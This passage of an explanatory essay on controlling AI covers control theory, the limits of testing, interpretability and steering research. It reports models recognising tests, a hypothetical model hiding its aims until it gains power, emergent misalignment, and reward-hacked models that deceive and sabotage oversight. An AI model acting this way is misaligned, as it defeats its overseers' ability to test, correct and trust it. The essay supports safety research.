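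This difference matters most for irreversible errors, such as a payment to a fraudster. Staff can respond to the cause by checking every change of bank details, without predicting which supplier the fraudster will impersonate.

### How many responses does a controller need?

Ashby's law of requisite variety limits what a controller with too few responses can do. Suppose the weather can leave a room anywhere from 1 to 8 degrees too cold, in whole degrees, and the heater has only two settings, off and one that adds 4 degrees. The best plan is to leave the heater off when the room would be 1 to 4 degrees too cold and turn it on when the room would be 5 to 8 degrees too cold. The room will still be 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees too cold, depending on the day.

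With the heater either off or on, the eight kinds of weather always lead to at least four different temperatures. At either setting, each kind of weather leads to a different temperature, so at most two kinds can lead to the same one, one with the heater off and the other with it on. A heater with four settings could reduce the number of different temperatures to two, and one with eight settings could reduce it to one.

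Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general form, *V*(*E*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*) − *K*. *V*(*E*), *V*(*D*) and *V*(*R*) are the variety of the outcomes, the disturbances and the responses, and *K* is the variety that the system absorbs without the controller's help. If we measure variety in bits, two possibilities have one bit, four have two and eight have three. The heater example has *K* = 0, so at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits remain, or four outcomes. If thick walls absorbed one bit of the weather's variety, the minimum would be two outcomes.

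People may still be able to control an AI system that can do more things than they can respond to. The calculation for the heater works only because different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the response is the same. A freeze on all payments breaks this condition, because the money stays in the bank whichever of a million schemes the agent attempts.

The freeze also stops every honest payment. To pay some invoices and hold others, the company needs at least two responses and a way to tell which invoice should get which. The law concerns only the number of outcomes, not how good each one is. If people are comfortable in a room up to 4 degrees below the target temperature, the heater with two settings is good enough.

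### How much does a controller need to know?

In 2000 Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on what a controller can do with the information it has. They measured uncertainty as entropy, also in bits, so that eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 3. Their result is

Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*(*X*;*C*)

The left side is the reduction in uncertainty that a controller achieves when it can observe the system. Δ*H*(open) is the largest reduction it could achieve without observing it, and *I*(*X*;*C*) is the number of bits of information it gains about the system's state. So each of those bits lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

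Suppose a light is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can either flip the switch or leave it alone. If the controller can't see the light, flipping the switch doesn't change the odds. If it can see the light, that one bit of information lets it ensure the light ends up off, by flipping the switch only when the light is on. But a controller with a button that always turns the light off doesn't need to see the light. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* illustrates the same difference with earplugs, which block noise without detecting it, and noise-cancelling headphones, which must detect the sound to produce the opposite wave.

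MIT News' *MIT researcher proposes ways to control chaotic systems* reported that control becomes possible when enough information is acquired and applied. However, the theorem only sets an upper limit on how much information can help, and it can help much less. In a game described in *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a computer picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits. If a player guesses the string correctly, it becomes 00000; otherwise it stays the same. Without any information, the player can at best reduce the uncertainty about the final string from 5 bits to 4.94. Knowing the first digit lets her reduce it only to 4.85 bits, while knowing all five lets her reduce it to zero.

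A reviewer who approves payments without opening the file gets no information about them, so she can't tell the good ones from the bad. She could still reject everything, like the button that always turns the light off. Adding more reviewers who don't open the file doesn't help, which is why the four-stage approval at Starbucks Korea failed.

Touchette and Lloyd also applied their result to chaos. When errors double at each step, a controller whose own actions can't shrink them needs at least one bit of information per step to stop them from growing. Errors on Heninger's pinball table grow fivefold with each bounce, so a player who could nudge the ball after every bounce would need at least log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits per bounce. With that much information and sufficiently precise nudges, she could in principle keep the ball between the disks indefinitely, even though she could never predict an uncorrected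 path 13 bounces ahead.

An agent can be perfectly predictable and still poorly controlled, for example if it sends every payment to the same fraudster. Touchette and Lloyd therefore call the ability to limit entropy, a measure of uncertainty, a prerequisite for control.

### Does a controller need a model?

Conant and Ashby prove a much narrower claim than the title of their paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If the title is true, people might have to understand an AI system in detail before they could control it.

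In the theorem, a regulator is optimal if it makes the outcomes as uniform as possible, and it is assumed to be able to respond to the exact state of the system. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes, it could make the outcomes more uniform by always choosing the response that leads to the more common one, so it isn't optimal. All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the simplest optimal regulator uses only one of them. Its response then depends only on the system's state, which is all that "model" means in the theorem.

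*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* objects that a device that merely copies its input would count as a model by this standard. A locked door, which responds to everyone in the same way, would also count. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that an optimal regulator may not be a model if it is more complicated than necessary.

The same article gives conditions under which a regulator must store an estimate of the system's state. The regulator must make the best possible decisions, receive information before it knows which task it will face, and keep as little of that information as it can. The possible tasks must also be varied enough that any difference in its estimate could matter. A payment filter always has the same task, so a list of approved accounts is enough. A manager who must handle whatever goes wrong comes closer to meeting these conditions, and she needs to know far more about the agent.

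*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the good regulator theorem that covers every regulator. If something keeps itself or its surroundings within an acceptable range, an observer can always describe it as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them. But these beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer chooses to describe the system. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that people must understand the inside of a neural network before they can control what it does.

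### Can tests show what a system has learned?

Even a simple controller relies on some facts about the system, such as how it responds to correction. People learn many such facts about neural networks by testing them. In the Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that tests can never show whether a language model will remain safe.

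He compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Every test result before that date is consistent with both rules. The date has now passed, but a later one would work just as well. There are endless rules of this kind, and although a network of fixed size can learn only a finite number of them, there are still far too many to test.

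Arvan's argument is logically correct, but it applies to everything we know from experience. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point about emeralds in the 1950s. Every emerald anyone has seen fits the rule "emeralds are green", but also fits "emeralds are green until 2050 and blue afterwards". If Arvan's argument made safety tests worthless, it would make bridge inspections worthless too. It would also undermine his own remedy, which is to manage AI as we manage people, by rewarding good behaviour and deterring bad behaviour, because we could only learn whether deterrence works on AI from a finite number of cases.

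We ignore the rule that emeralds will turn blue in 2050 because we know of nothing that would make them change colour then. Similar reasoning partly applies to neural networks. A rule that includes a date is more complicated than one without, and training is less likely to produce it unless it improves the model's score.

Arvan is more convincing when he discusses motive. If a model has aims that its developers would correct, it may be better able to achieve them by hiding them until nobody can interfere. An emerald has no such motive to appear green. A clean record is weaker evidence about anyone who could benefit from faking one. But this argument depends on how likely models are to have such aims and to recognise when hiding them would help. A proof about finite data can't establish either likelihood, because both depend on the particular system.

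### What a clean test record proves

Testers can put a limit on a model's failure rate without knowing which rule it has learned, provided they draw test cases at random from the cases it will handle in use. A model that fails once in 1,000 cases has only about a 5 per cent chance (0.999^3000) of getting through 3,000 independent cases without a failure, so a clean run of that length gives testers 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

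A failure rate limit of 0.1 per cent may be enough for a small company, but a model used a million times a day could still fail 1,000 times daily. To lower the limit to one failure a day, testers would need about 3 million cases without a failure, and to lower it to one a year they would need about 1.1 billion. A single failure during testing also raises the number of cases needed to establish the 0.1 per cent limit from about 3,000 to about 4,700.

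Test cases are often less independent than they look. If a tester makes 3,000 invoices by changing the names and amounts in 30 templates, she may have done little more than 30 independent tests. A perfect score would then show only that the failure rate is probably below about 10 per cent. It would be even weaker evidence if she had retrained the agent on the cases it failed and run the same tests again.

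Knowing the average failure rate also doesn't protect a company against a fraudster who looks for failures and repeats them. The rate counts all failures equally, even though one emptied bank account could close the company and 1,000 misspelt names would only be a nuisance.

The statistical calculation also fails for Arvan's rule with a date, because it assumes that future cases resemble the test cases, and nobody can draw test cases from the future.

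### When a model recognises the test

Test cases and real cases can also differ today, if the model can distinguish them. Arvan wrote in 2025 that language models can detect when people are testing them, though he gave no figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes tests done before release harder to trust.

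A model can behave differently in tests without intending to deceive anyone. Tests often look artificial, with a supplier called Test Company Ltd, suspiciously round amounts and an inbox containing three emails. Training may have made the model more careful with material that looks like a test. Whatever the cause, 3,000 tests without a failure are evidence of a low failure rate only in tests. If the agent handles real invoices differently, its failure rate on those could be much higher.

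Testers can make their cases more realistic by using old company records. They can also plant a few false invoices among the live ones each week and check how the agent handles them. If the agent can't tell which invoices are false, it can't behave better on those than on the real ones. But this test requires letting the agent work with real money, so the company also needs a payment limit that holds even if the agent spots every false invoice.

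## Does understanding a network's parts give control over the whole?

If a model can recognise a test, its developer may learn more by looking inside it than by testing it again. Researchers call this mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes its aim as understanding the computations behind a network's abilities well enough to serve concrete scientific and engineering goals. An accounts department might use it to find out why its AI agent approved a strange invoice and whether the agent would approve a similar one.

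### How researchers find concepts in a network

When a model reads an invoice, every neuron produces a number called its activation. Researchers first hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, and some neurons in image classifiers did. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) describes a neuron that responded to cars and took signals from neurons that responded to wheels. But most neurons in language models turned out to respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas.

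The jumble lets a model represent more concepts than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a network has only two neurons but has to keep track of invoices, refunds and fraud. It can give each concept a direction, like three arrows spaced evenly around a circle:

- Invoice: (1, 0)
- Refund: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Fraud: (−0.5, −0.87)

To measure how strongly a concept is present, we multiply the two activations by that concept's two numbers and add the results. If a text is only about an invoice, the activations are (1, 0), so "invoice" scores 1 and the other two concepts score −0.5. If the text is about an invoice and a refund, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. If all three concepts are present, the activations cancel out to (0, 0), the same as for a text with none of them. So the arrangement works when few concepts come up together,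 but a researcher who watches only the first neuron will see it react to all three.

Researchers call a direction that represents a concept a "feature". To find features in a real model, they often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a very long list. Its training penalises both the error in the rewritten activations and the number of directions used. Researchers or an AI model then infer what a direction means from the texts that activate it.

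Anthropic found over 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet this way, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, 30 million would be at most 3 per cent of them.

### Tracing a circuit and testing it

A circuit is a group of connected features that carries out a step of the model's work. When someone asks a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and the features for Texas and "capital" together activate one for Austin. This shows that the model identifies Texas as an intermediate step, which nobody could tell from the answer alone.

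Researchers have to test such an account, because features can be active together without one causing the other. They might replace the activity for Texas with the activity for California. If the account is right, the model should now answer Sacramento.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applies this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company was selling at the time. For each prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a partial map of the steps between prompt and answer. They treated the map as a set of hypotheses and tested them by changing the model's internal activity. They got a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from these successes.

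A quarter is impressive for a commercial model that people once considered a black box, but far too little for an accounts department that wants to know why its agent made a particular payment. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so even with a perfect graph for one invoice, the department wouldn't know what the agent will do with the next.

### The case for looking inside

Amodei's main argument concerns deception, which a model's behaviour may not reveal. He compares looking for it by interacting with the model to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may teach you something but is obviously unreliable. If developers could see the model's reasoning directly, they could catch it deceiving them or find convincing evidence that the worry is overblown.

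He wants interpretability to work like a medical scan. A doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug, and scans again to see whether it is working. A developer could similarly scan a model for a tendency to lie, retrain it, and scan it again. This is a control loop in which interpretability detects the problem and training corrects it.

Anthropic has tried a small version of this. One team deliberately put a flaw into a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams tried to find out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But one of the researchers later pointed out that semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, had also done well, which weakens the exercise as evidence that looking inside the model helps.

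Amodei wrote that he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years, scans would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, and Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most model problems by 2027. He worried that AI itself might advance faster.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the goal of understanding networks completely. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compares correcting a model without understanding it to fixing software by changing settings until the fault disappears. The software works again, but nobody can predict when it will fail because nobody knows why the fix worked.

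Suppose a developer retrains an accounts agent until it stops paying duplicate invoices. The agent may have learned to compare invoice numbers, or it may have learned to reject everything from the one supplier who sent most of the duplicates in the training data. If the tests use the same supplier, both versions pass, but only the first will still work if another supplier sends duplicates next year. A developer who could see which circuit the agent uses could tell which rule it had learned without waiting for it to fail.

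### Hendrycks's case against the parts

Hendrycks thinks this research is looking at the wrong level. His argument in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) goes roughly as follows:

1. Scientists don't explain complex systems from their smallest parts. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule of air, and psychologists don't count the contribution of every neuron to a thought.
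2. Large neural networks are complex systems too, and may not contain any step-by-step reasoning that a person could follow.
3. A useful explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp, but a model's weights fill terabytes. If a paragraph could replace them, nobody would have needed such a large model.
4. Shortening an explanation removes the rare cases, and those are often where the danger lies.

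He adds that the field has a poor record. In 2015 researchers began producing pictures of what individual neurons in image networks respond to, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. In the language model BERT, one neuron showed a clear pattern in one set of sentences but not in another. Google DeepMind researchers spent months studying how the company's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla does one task, but their account became less accurate when they changed the task's format slightly.

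The cases of BERT and Chinchilla count more against looking for circuits than the failures of saliency maps, which are about the image and aren't meant to explain what the network's parts do. The two cases suggest that an explanation can be right about the examples that researchers studied and wrong about others. Interpretability was supposed to tell developers more than tests can, but an explanation checked only on a sample of texts has the same limit as a test, because researchers can rely on it only for cases like those in the sample.

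In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford replies that biologists still study living things, which should be much harder to understand than neural networks. He also disputes that interpretability has a poor record, and credits it with several improvements to networks, such as a better image classifier in 2013. These benefits are real, but they don't answer Hendrycks's doubts about safety, because improving a classifier doesn't necessarily make it safer.

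### Does safety need an explanation of everything?

Hendrycks is surely right that nobody will fit a large model into a paragraph, since a terabyte model is a billion times as large as a kilobyte paragraph. But an explanation can be useful even if no one person can hold it all in mind. A mechanic can work on an airliner without knowing every part by heart, because she can look up the page she needs in the manual.

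One reader of Gao's essay objected that this doesn't work for a network. To be certain of the answer to even one question, a person has to understand the rest of the network too, in order to show that nothing there would change the answer.

This objection is much stronger against attempts to rule out faults than against attempts to find them. Suppose a developer discovers a circuit that makes her agent approve any invoice containing the phrase "as agreed by phone". She needs to fix it, even if she understands nothing else about the agent. But to show that no such circuit exists for any phrase, she would have to account for everything that could affect an approval. A summary that covers 99.9 per cent of the agent's decisions might still leave out the phrase that a fraudster will use.

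Safety doesn't require explaining everything the model knows. How the agent represents music that expresses discontent matters only if it affects payments. But showing that it has no effect on payments may take nearly as much work as explaining the representation itself. A payment limit outside the model avoids this problem, but nobody has arranged the inside of a trained network so that a similar limit would hold regardless of what the rest of the network does.

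### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether features help with a practical task, detecting users who want a model to do something harmful. They compared two ways of reading the activations of Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters.

One method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a number, adds up the results, and flags the request if the total is high enough. The researchers set the numbers by training the probe on labelled examples. The other method used one feature, or a small group of features, from a sparse autoencoder.

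The team expected probes that used features to do better on unfamiliar requests than probes that used every activation, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples. To test this, they trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from different sources, with different jailbreaks (tricks to get past a model's refusals). They also disguised some harmless requests as harmful ones, for example by asking the model to repeat an alarming text in capitals.

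The result was the opposite of what they expected. The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, which means it would score a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one more than 999 times in 1,000. A single feature couldn't even fit the training examples. About 20 features could, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

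The features did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. A probe could therefore have learned that anything with a question mark was safe. The researchers corrected this before making the comparison, and the correction may have helped the linear probe as well. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) found that simpler methods could also reveal such flaws in data, and that adding features to ordinary methods of detecting concepts gave no consistent improvement.

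*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests why. It tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. This is possible because the same data can be described accurately in the wrong terms. In a city whose streets run north and east, you can give any address as a distance northeast plus a distance northwest, but neither direction follows a street.

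These results are good evidence against current sparse autoencoders. They are weaker evidence against Amodei's larger hope, because the probe had thousands of labeled examples of what it was supposed to find. Developers often lack such examples, since they can't label examples of a problem they don't know about.

Even an excellent probe may raise too many false alarms. Suppose one catches 99 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests will produce 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A company could use such a probe to decide which requests to examine more closely, but blocking everything it flags would annoy many honest customers.

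### Why Nanda's team changed its aims

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and took part in the experiment with probes, once hoped to understand networks almost completely. He has been more pessimistic about this since mid-2024, according to *Neel Nanda*, a profile by MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in 2025, reported that Nanda considered the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead". In the interview, Nanda called himself a convert to probes, which he described as simple and boring but effective.

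His team gave its reasons in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, so the experiment doesn't reveal what the disabled part was doing. Modern agents also work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, which makes their behavior much harder to trace than a single answer about Dallas.

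The team now starts with a practical problem, tries the simplest method first, and measures whether it works. One of its examples comes from Anthropic, whose tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activity connected with being tested, and when they subtracted it, the model misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders worked no better.

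The researchers understood very little of the model, but they still got better at noticing when it went wrong. The 8 per cent figure calls for some caution because, as the DeepMind team points out, it is hard to know whether changing a model's activity reveals how it behaves outside tests or causes some of the bad behaviour as a side effect.

Nanda's team considers complete understanding one bet among several, and thinks most additional researchers would achieve more by working on other approaches. It hasn't shown that complete understanding is impossible, and doesn't claim to have.

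### Training networks that are easier to read

If ordinary networks are too tangled to understand, developers could train less tangled ones. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), by Gao and others at OpenAI, describes one attempt. During training, the researchers forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. They then removed everything the model didn't need for a particular task and examined what was left.

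One task was to close a quotation in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The resulting circuit was small enough to draw in full. Gao compares such circuits with one that other researchers found in an ordinary model in 2022. That earlier circuit worked out who receives the drink in a sentence like "Mary and John were thirsty, so John gave a drink to". It had more than two dozen components with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and still left out part of the network. The new circuits explain behaviour of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

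The OpenAI researchers also tested their circuits fairly strictly. They replaced the activity of everything outside a circuit with its average over the training text, and the model could still do the task. This shows the circuit is enough for the task, but not that every other part of the model is as easy to understand. Gao admits that neurons picked at random are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. He also writes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has proposed.

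The main drawback of making a model's weights sparser is that the model becomes less capable as it becomes easier to understand. The researchers consider it unlikely that anyone will train the most advanced models this way. They hope to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one, layer by layer, so that people can study the sparse model in its place, but their results are preliminary. Developers would also have to show that the sparse model does the same as the ordinary one in the rare cases that matter most.

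This research weakens Hendrycks's suggestion that a network may contain no understandable steps, since these models contain some. It doesn't show that the models companies sell contain any. Gao's next goal is a fully understandable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018.

### Starting from the top

Hendrycks proposes representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons rather than individual neurons or circuits. For example, a researcher can record a model's activations when it is honest and when it is dishonest, find the pattern that differs, and then monitor that pattern or change its strength. Hendrycks reports that he and his colleagues have used such methods to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. He also notes that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the whole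 matters more than any one part.

The two approaches are closer than this dispute makes them sound, because a feature from a sparse autoencoder is also a pattern across many neurons. But an autoencoder is supposed to list all the concepts in a model, including ones nobody thought of, while representation engineering starts with a concept the researcher has chosen. The linear probe's success supports starting with a chosen concept when there are good examples of it.

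Good examples of deception are hard to get. Researchers can tell a model to lie and record what happens, but lying on request may look different inside the network from lying to avoid correction. The DeepMind team warns that a lie detector could do very well on a test but catch only models that think something like "I should lie now".

A detector can also stop working when developers use it in training. If they penalise a model each time the detector finds deception, training may produce a model that deceives in a way the detector misses. Another reader of Gao's essay gave this as a reason to seek deeper understanding, which might show developers why the model deceives and let them fix the cause.

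### Grown without a science

AI companies agree that they don't design what their models do. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says the company designs "the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". Amodei compares a developer to someone who chooses a plant, waters it and puts up a trellis, but can't predict its exact shape. Potts, by contrast, calls neural networks systems "that we designed and built ourselves". People do design the network's layout and the training program, but the weights come from training.

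Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Eliezer Yudkowsky draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from this than Amodei does. They think people could in principle control an AI smarter than themselves if they had a mature science of how such minds work. But no such science exists, and they doubt anyone will develop it in time. They don't share Hendrycks's objection to studying the parts. Yudkowsky has called interpretability one of the few research directions on the way to anything important.

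In 2023 Soares described what a real science of AI would look like. Researchers could write small programs by hand to do things that only trained networks can do so far. They could predict a network's strange failures before anyone saw them. Several teams would have competing theories about how AI would change as it became more capable, and regulators could ask which theories had survived testing. The field has barely begun to meet this standard, though the sparse circuits are a step towards it.

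Soares thinks that even good progress in understanding networks would bring three problems. Anyone who works out how a network thinks will see how to make it think better, probably before they see how to make it safe. Until the science matures, officials won't be able to tell a real safety method from a fake one. And when an AI first has a real opportunity to take power, people will have to rely on their theory in a situation they couldn't test beforehand. He compares testing an AI before then to making a man pretend dictator of a town to find out whether he would abuse real power over a country. The test is unreliable because the man knows that the townspeople can still throw him out.

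Critics reply that Soares has an odd idea of science, since researchers now have working AI systems to study, and earlier theorists of the mind had none. The history of steam engines gives the critics some support. Engineers built them for more than a century before physicists worked out thermodynamics, and they learned a great deal from the engines that failed. But many boilers exploded, and people could learn from the explosions only because most people survived them. How much science developers need before they build something therefore depends on how bad its worst failure could be. For an accounts agent with a payment limit, a good probe and a clerk who reads the alerts may be enough. Soares and Yudkowsky are talking about an AI whose first serious failure would leave no one alive to learn from it, and no method tested so far comes close to ruling that out.

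## How reliably can developers steer the systems they have?

Developers can steer a model they don't understand, just as people trained dogs for thousands of years without understanding a dog's brain. In 2023 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in the essay "AI is easy to control" that developers have far more power over a model than anyone has over a person. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a much more pessimistic reply by Steven Byrnes, reports that Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent.

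### The optimists' case

A developer can choose all of a model's training data and the exact reward for each output. After an experiment, she can restore the model to its earlier state and try something else. Parents and teachers can change only a small part of what a child sees and hears, and they can't decide what the child's brain will treat as a reward. Pope points out that an employer can't put electrodes in an employee's brain to make him more devoted to his job, but researchers routinely do the equivalent to models.

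Pope doesn't count jailbreaks as evidence that models are hard to control, because a user who talks a model out of its rules is also controlling it. In Pope's view, the model follows whoever steered it last. That may be true, but it matters to a company who does the steering. If a fraudster's email can redirect the agent in its accounts department, the company has lost control of that agent, even though the agent is very easy to steer.

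A critic objected in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that having a network's weights is far from understanding them. Pope replied that his argument had almost nothing to do with understanding. His point was that training can directly adjust every weight towards the behaviour a developer rewards, whereas a teacher cannot directly adjust a pupil's brain.

Such adjustments are reliable if they produce the change the developer wanted and no others. In 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4, Pope thought each of the company's assistants so far had been more reliably aligned than the one before, and he saw no strong reason for the trend to reverse suddenly. Researchers have since tested how precise steering is and whether the trend has continued.

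### When narrow training changes the whole model

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that had a security hole. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code and also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. It differs from a jailbreak because, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes, the model may still refuse a directly harmful request.

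Betley's team also ran a control in which the user asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as teaching a computer security class. Training on these examples did not make the model malicious, even though the code was just as insecure. So the model seems to have learned from what the answers implied about the assistant's character, and secretly giving people dangerous code implies malice.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that the effect wasn't limited to code. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer, then asked the copies 44 questions that might elicit bad behaviour. They counted an answer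 as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical, a stricter standard than Betley's.

The copies trained on wrong answers became misaligned, unlike those trained on correct answers. One copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, so someone skimming the training data could miss the more harmful examples.

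The same thing happened when the researchers rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers instead of showing it examples. A reward is only a number and carries much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues inferred that the broad change must be easy to trigger, perhaps because the model already represents something like it.

To find out what that was, they used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activity before and after the training. From 2.1 million features they selected 1,000 whose activity had increased, then tested which of these changed the model's behaviour. The one with the strongest effect was active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better.

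Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during pre-training, including villains. Training on bad advice strengthens whatever makes bad advice more likely, including a character who would enjoy giving it and would also want to rule the world. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in four other models to web pages, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds that researchers can identify the relevant patterns before the harmful training begins, so the training can't have created them.

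Sparse autoencoders did badly compared with a simple probe in Google DeepMind's experiment, but Wang and colleagues report making faster progress with them than with simpler methods. They acknowledge that theirs was a fairly easy case, since they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and had a copy of the model from before it went wrong.

**Reversing the damage took very little training.** After about 120 examples of secure code, the model that had learned from insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1 per cent of the time. Retraining on correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing the rate to 0.5 per cent, but it left the model more likely to write insecure code than retraining on secure code did. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to normal by the end of retraining.

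Such an easy repair supports Belrose and Pope's argument, but a developer has to notice the problem before fixing it. Wang and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of good and bad data. Their tests detected misalignment once a quarter of the health advice or three-quarters of the code was wrong. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the data was wrong, while the tests still detected no misalignment. Monitoring that feature would have given a developer an early warning.

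In a more realistic experiment, the researchers rewarded models for cheating on real coding tasks. These models showed no misalignment on the 44 questions, but they deceived people more and were more likely to sabotage oversight. A developer who used only those questions would have approved the models.

Developers may become able to predict some side effects before training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a test question, recorded before the harmful training, helped predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. A developer could use such predictions to identify which questions to worry about, but only among those she had thought to ask.

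### Instructions work better than edits

Training changes a model for every user, while an instruction or an edit to the model's activations can change a single conversation. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these ways of steering on two small Google models, the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Christopher Potts, a co-author, defends the record of interpretability research.

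The researchers took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tried to make the models include each one in answers to ordinary requests. Another language model gave each answer three marks of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, responding to the request, and fluency. The researchers combined the marks with a harmonic mean, which is three divided by the sum of 1/mark. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any mark makes the whole score zero, so a fluent paragraph about the bridge scores zero if it doesn't respond to the user's question about tax.

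They also measured how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | How it steers | Detection | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds an instruction | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Best fine-tuning method | Trains on examples of the concept | – | 0.74 |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | Adds a direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.94 | 0.54 |
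| Difference in means | Adds the average difference between texts with and without the concept | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Adds the direction of one feature | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | Adds the direction that best detects the concept | 0.94 | 0.10 |

Simply prompting the model worked best, and it worked much better on the larger model (a score of about 1.07) than on the smaller one (about 0.71). That fits Pope's expectation that models become easier to control as they grow.

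The linear probe was nearly the best method for detecting a concept but one of the worst for steering. So a developer who finds a direction that reliably detects fraud in her agent's activity can't assume that subtracting it will make the agent honest, because the direction may reflect the fraud without causing it.

Editing activations was also imprecise. The researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept and kept the best one, but stronger edits always made the answers less relevant to the request. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reports that such edits can have a worse side effect, making a model broadly misaligned, just as narrow training can.

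Sparse autoencoders may steer better than their original score suggests. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used labelled examples to choose and label the features, and its results came close to those of LoRA, one of the fine-tuning methods in AxBench. But LoRA averaged only 0.62 in the original comparison, so prompting remained well ahead.

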